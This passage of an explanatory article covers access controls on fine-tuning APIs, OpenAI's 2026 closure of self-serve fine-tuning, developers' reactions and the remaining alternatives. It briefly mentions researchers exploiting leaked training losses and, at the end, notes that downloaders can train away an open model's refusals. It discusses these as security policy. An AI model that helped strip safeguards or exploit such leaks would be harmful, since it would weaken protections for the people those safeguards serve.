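A provider could report only averages to most customers and give detailed metrics to those it has vetted. OpenAI has often offered more to selected customers. Before it opened fine-tuning of GPT-4o in August 2024, it tested the service with a handful of partners, including Cosine, whose software-engineering assistant runs on a fine-tuned GPT-4o. OpenAI also built custom models for organisations with very large amounts of data through a separate programme, which included work on case law with Harvey, a company that makes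 AI tools for lawyers.

Access to OpenAI's models with cybersecurity skills still varies by customer. OpenAI tells users of one such model, a preview that will shut down in February 2027, to move to the most capable cyber model available to them.

For fine-tuning, this approach would serve researchers who need a probability for every token. The provider could ask them to describe their project and agree not to share the probabilities, and could limit their access to a few months. An anonymous attacker would no longer get precise losses, but a dishonest researcher or someone with a stolen account still could.

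Vetting tends to favour large companies and well-known universities, which can fill in the forms and already have contacts at the provider. It also gives the provider some control over who studies its faults. Labunets and colleagues found the leak using the same interface as any other developer. Under a vetting scheme, they might have had to ask Google for permission to look for weaknesses in its service. Researchers can't count on getting such permission, though providers sometimes give it, as OpenAI did when it let Carlini and colleagues attack its models.

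### OpenAI's closure of self-serve fine-tuning

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. On 7 May 2026, it stopped accepting tuning jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July, it also stopped accepting them from organisations that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers won't be able to create jobs from 6 January 2027, but existing tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models.

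Many customers won't be able to use their tuned models for long. OpenAI plans to retire GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with their tuned versions, on 14 January 2027. A model tuned just before the January deadline would last little more than a week, unless the customer could arrange dedicated capacity. OpenAI was due to retire tuned versions of several other models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and o4-mini, on 23 October 2026.

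OpenAI announced the January retirements on 14 October, three months ahead. Its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. OpenAI's schedule doesn't mention any such concern or give another reason for the shorter notice.

OpenAI explained the closure in an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). It said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are much better at following instructions and formats, and that prompting is now cheaper and faster, so it sees fewer uses that require fine-tuning. The quoted passages don't mention security, and there is no public evidence that leaked losses influenced the decision.

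Some people in the industry agree with OpenAI about demand. Rinat Abdullin, who runs an AI consultancy, wrote in a LinkedIn post quoted by Sawers that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow compared with the alternatives. Laurie Voss of Arize, which makes monitoring tools for AI systems, thinks a few specialised companies are training models more than ever, while most developers now improve the prompts and tools around a model instead. Sawers wrote the article for Tessl, which sells products for improving those prompts and tools and so has an interest in this view.

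Several developers on OpenAI's forum objected. In *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, one wrote that general models were never accurate enough for every profession. Another used a tuned version of GPT-4.1 to create characters and had found that prompts and retrieved documents couldn't produce a consistent personality. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one developer worried that the money already spent on tuning had been wasted, and another regretted losing a way to experiment.

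Developers also guessed at other motives. One thought that OpenAI was short of processors and might bring fine-tuning back when it had more. *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability* suggests that OpenAI may have wanted to save money, and says the closure hurt the main appeal of its services. None of the developers offered evidence about OpenAI's reasoning.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible for customers who used fine-tuning mainly to get answers in a fixed format. But a fall in demand may partly reflect which models customers could tune. According to one of the forum posts, they could use supervised fine-tuning only on GPT-4.1 models and reinforcement fine-tuning only on o4-mini. So they had to choose between a tuned older model and an untuned newer one. If many chose the newer model, that doesn't show how many would have paid to tune GPT-5.5.

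### Where developers can still fine-tune

Google Cloud remains the clearest alternative among closed-weight services, since it is still adding new Gemini models. Microsoft's May 2026 documentation also lists fine-tuning as a feature of its Foundry platform. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models on its own systems, so OpenAI's closure doesn't automatically apply there. Microsoft announced fine-tuning for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini in 2025, but customers would need to check how long it will keep those models.

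In May 2026, Sawers also listed Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's platform as an option, though it may have ended in September when Claude 3 Haiku was retired. Amazon's own Nova models are another possibility.

Customers who switch providers can't take their tuned model with them. They have to reformat their examples, train again with different settings, and repeat their tests on a base model that may have different strengths and weaknesses.

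Developers can also tune an open-weight model on their own machines or through a service such as Tinker. OpenAI's closure doesn't affect LoRA or QLoRA, a variant that saves memory by storing the base model's parameters less precisely. Developers can choose any learning rate and run as many jobs as they can afford. A hospital that trains on its own computers doesn't have to show its records to any provider.

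In exchange, the developer has to find or rent suitable hardware and test the tuned model for safety. The open model may also be worse at the task than the closed one it replaces. The size of the gap depends on the task, so a developer would have to test both models.

The access controls described here don't work on someone who has downloaded a model. Nobody can check their identity, count their fine-tuning jobs or stop them from training away the model's refusals. If tighter rules on closed services lead more companies to build products on open models, those products will run on models that attackers can study in full.
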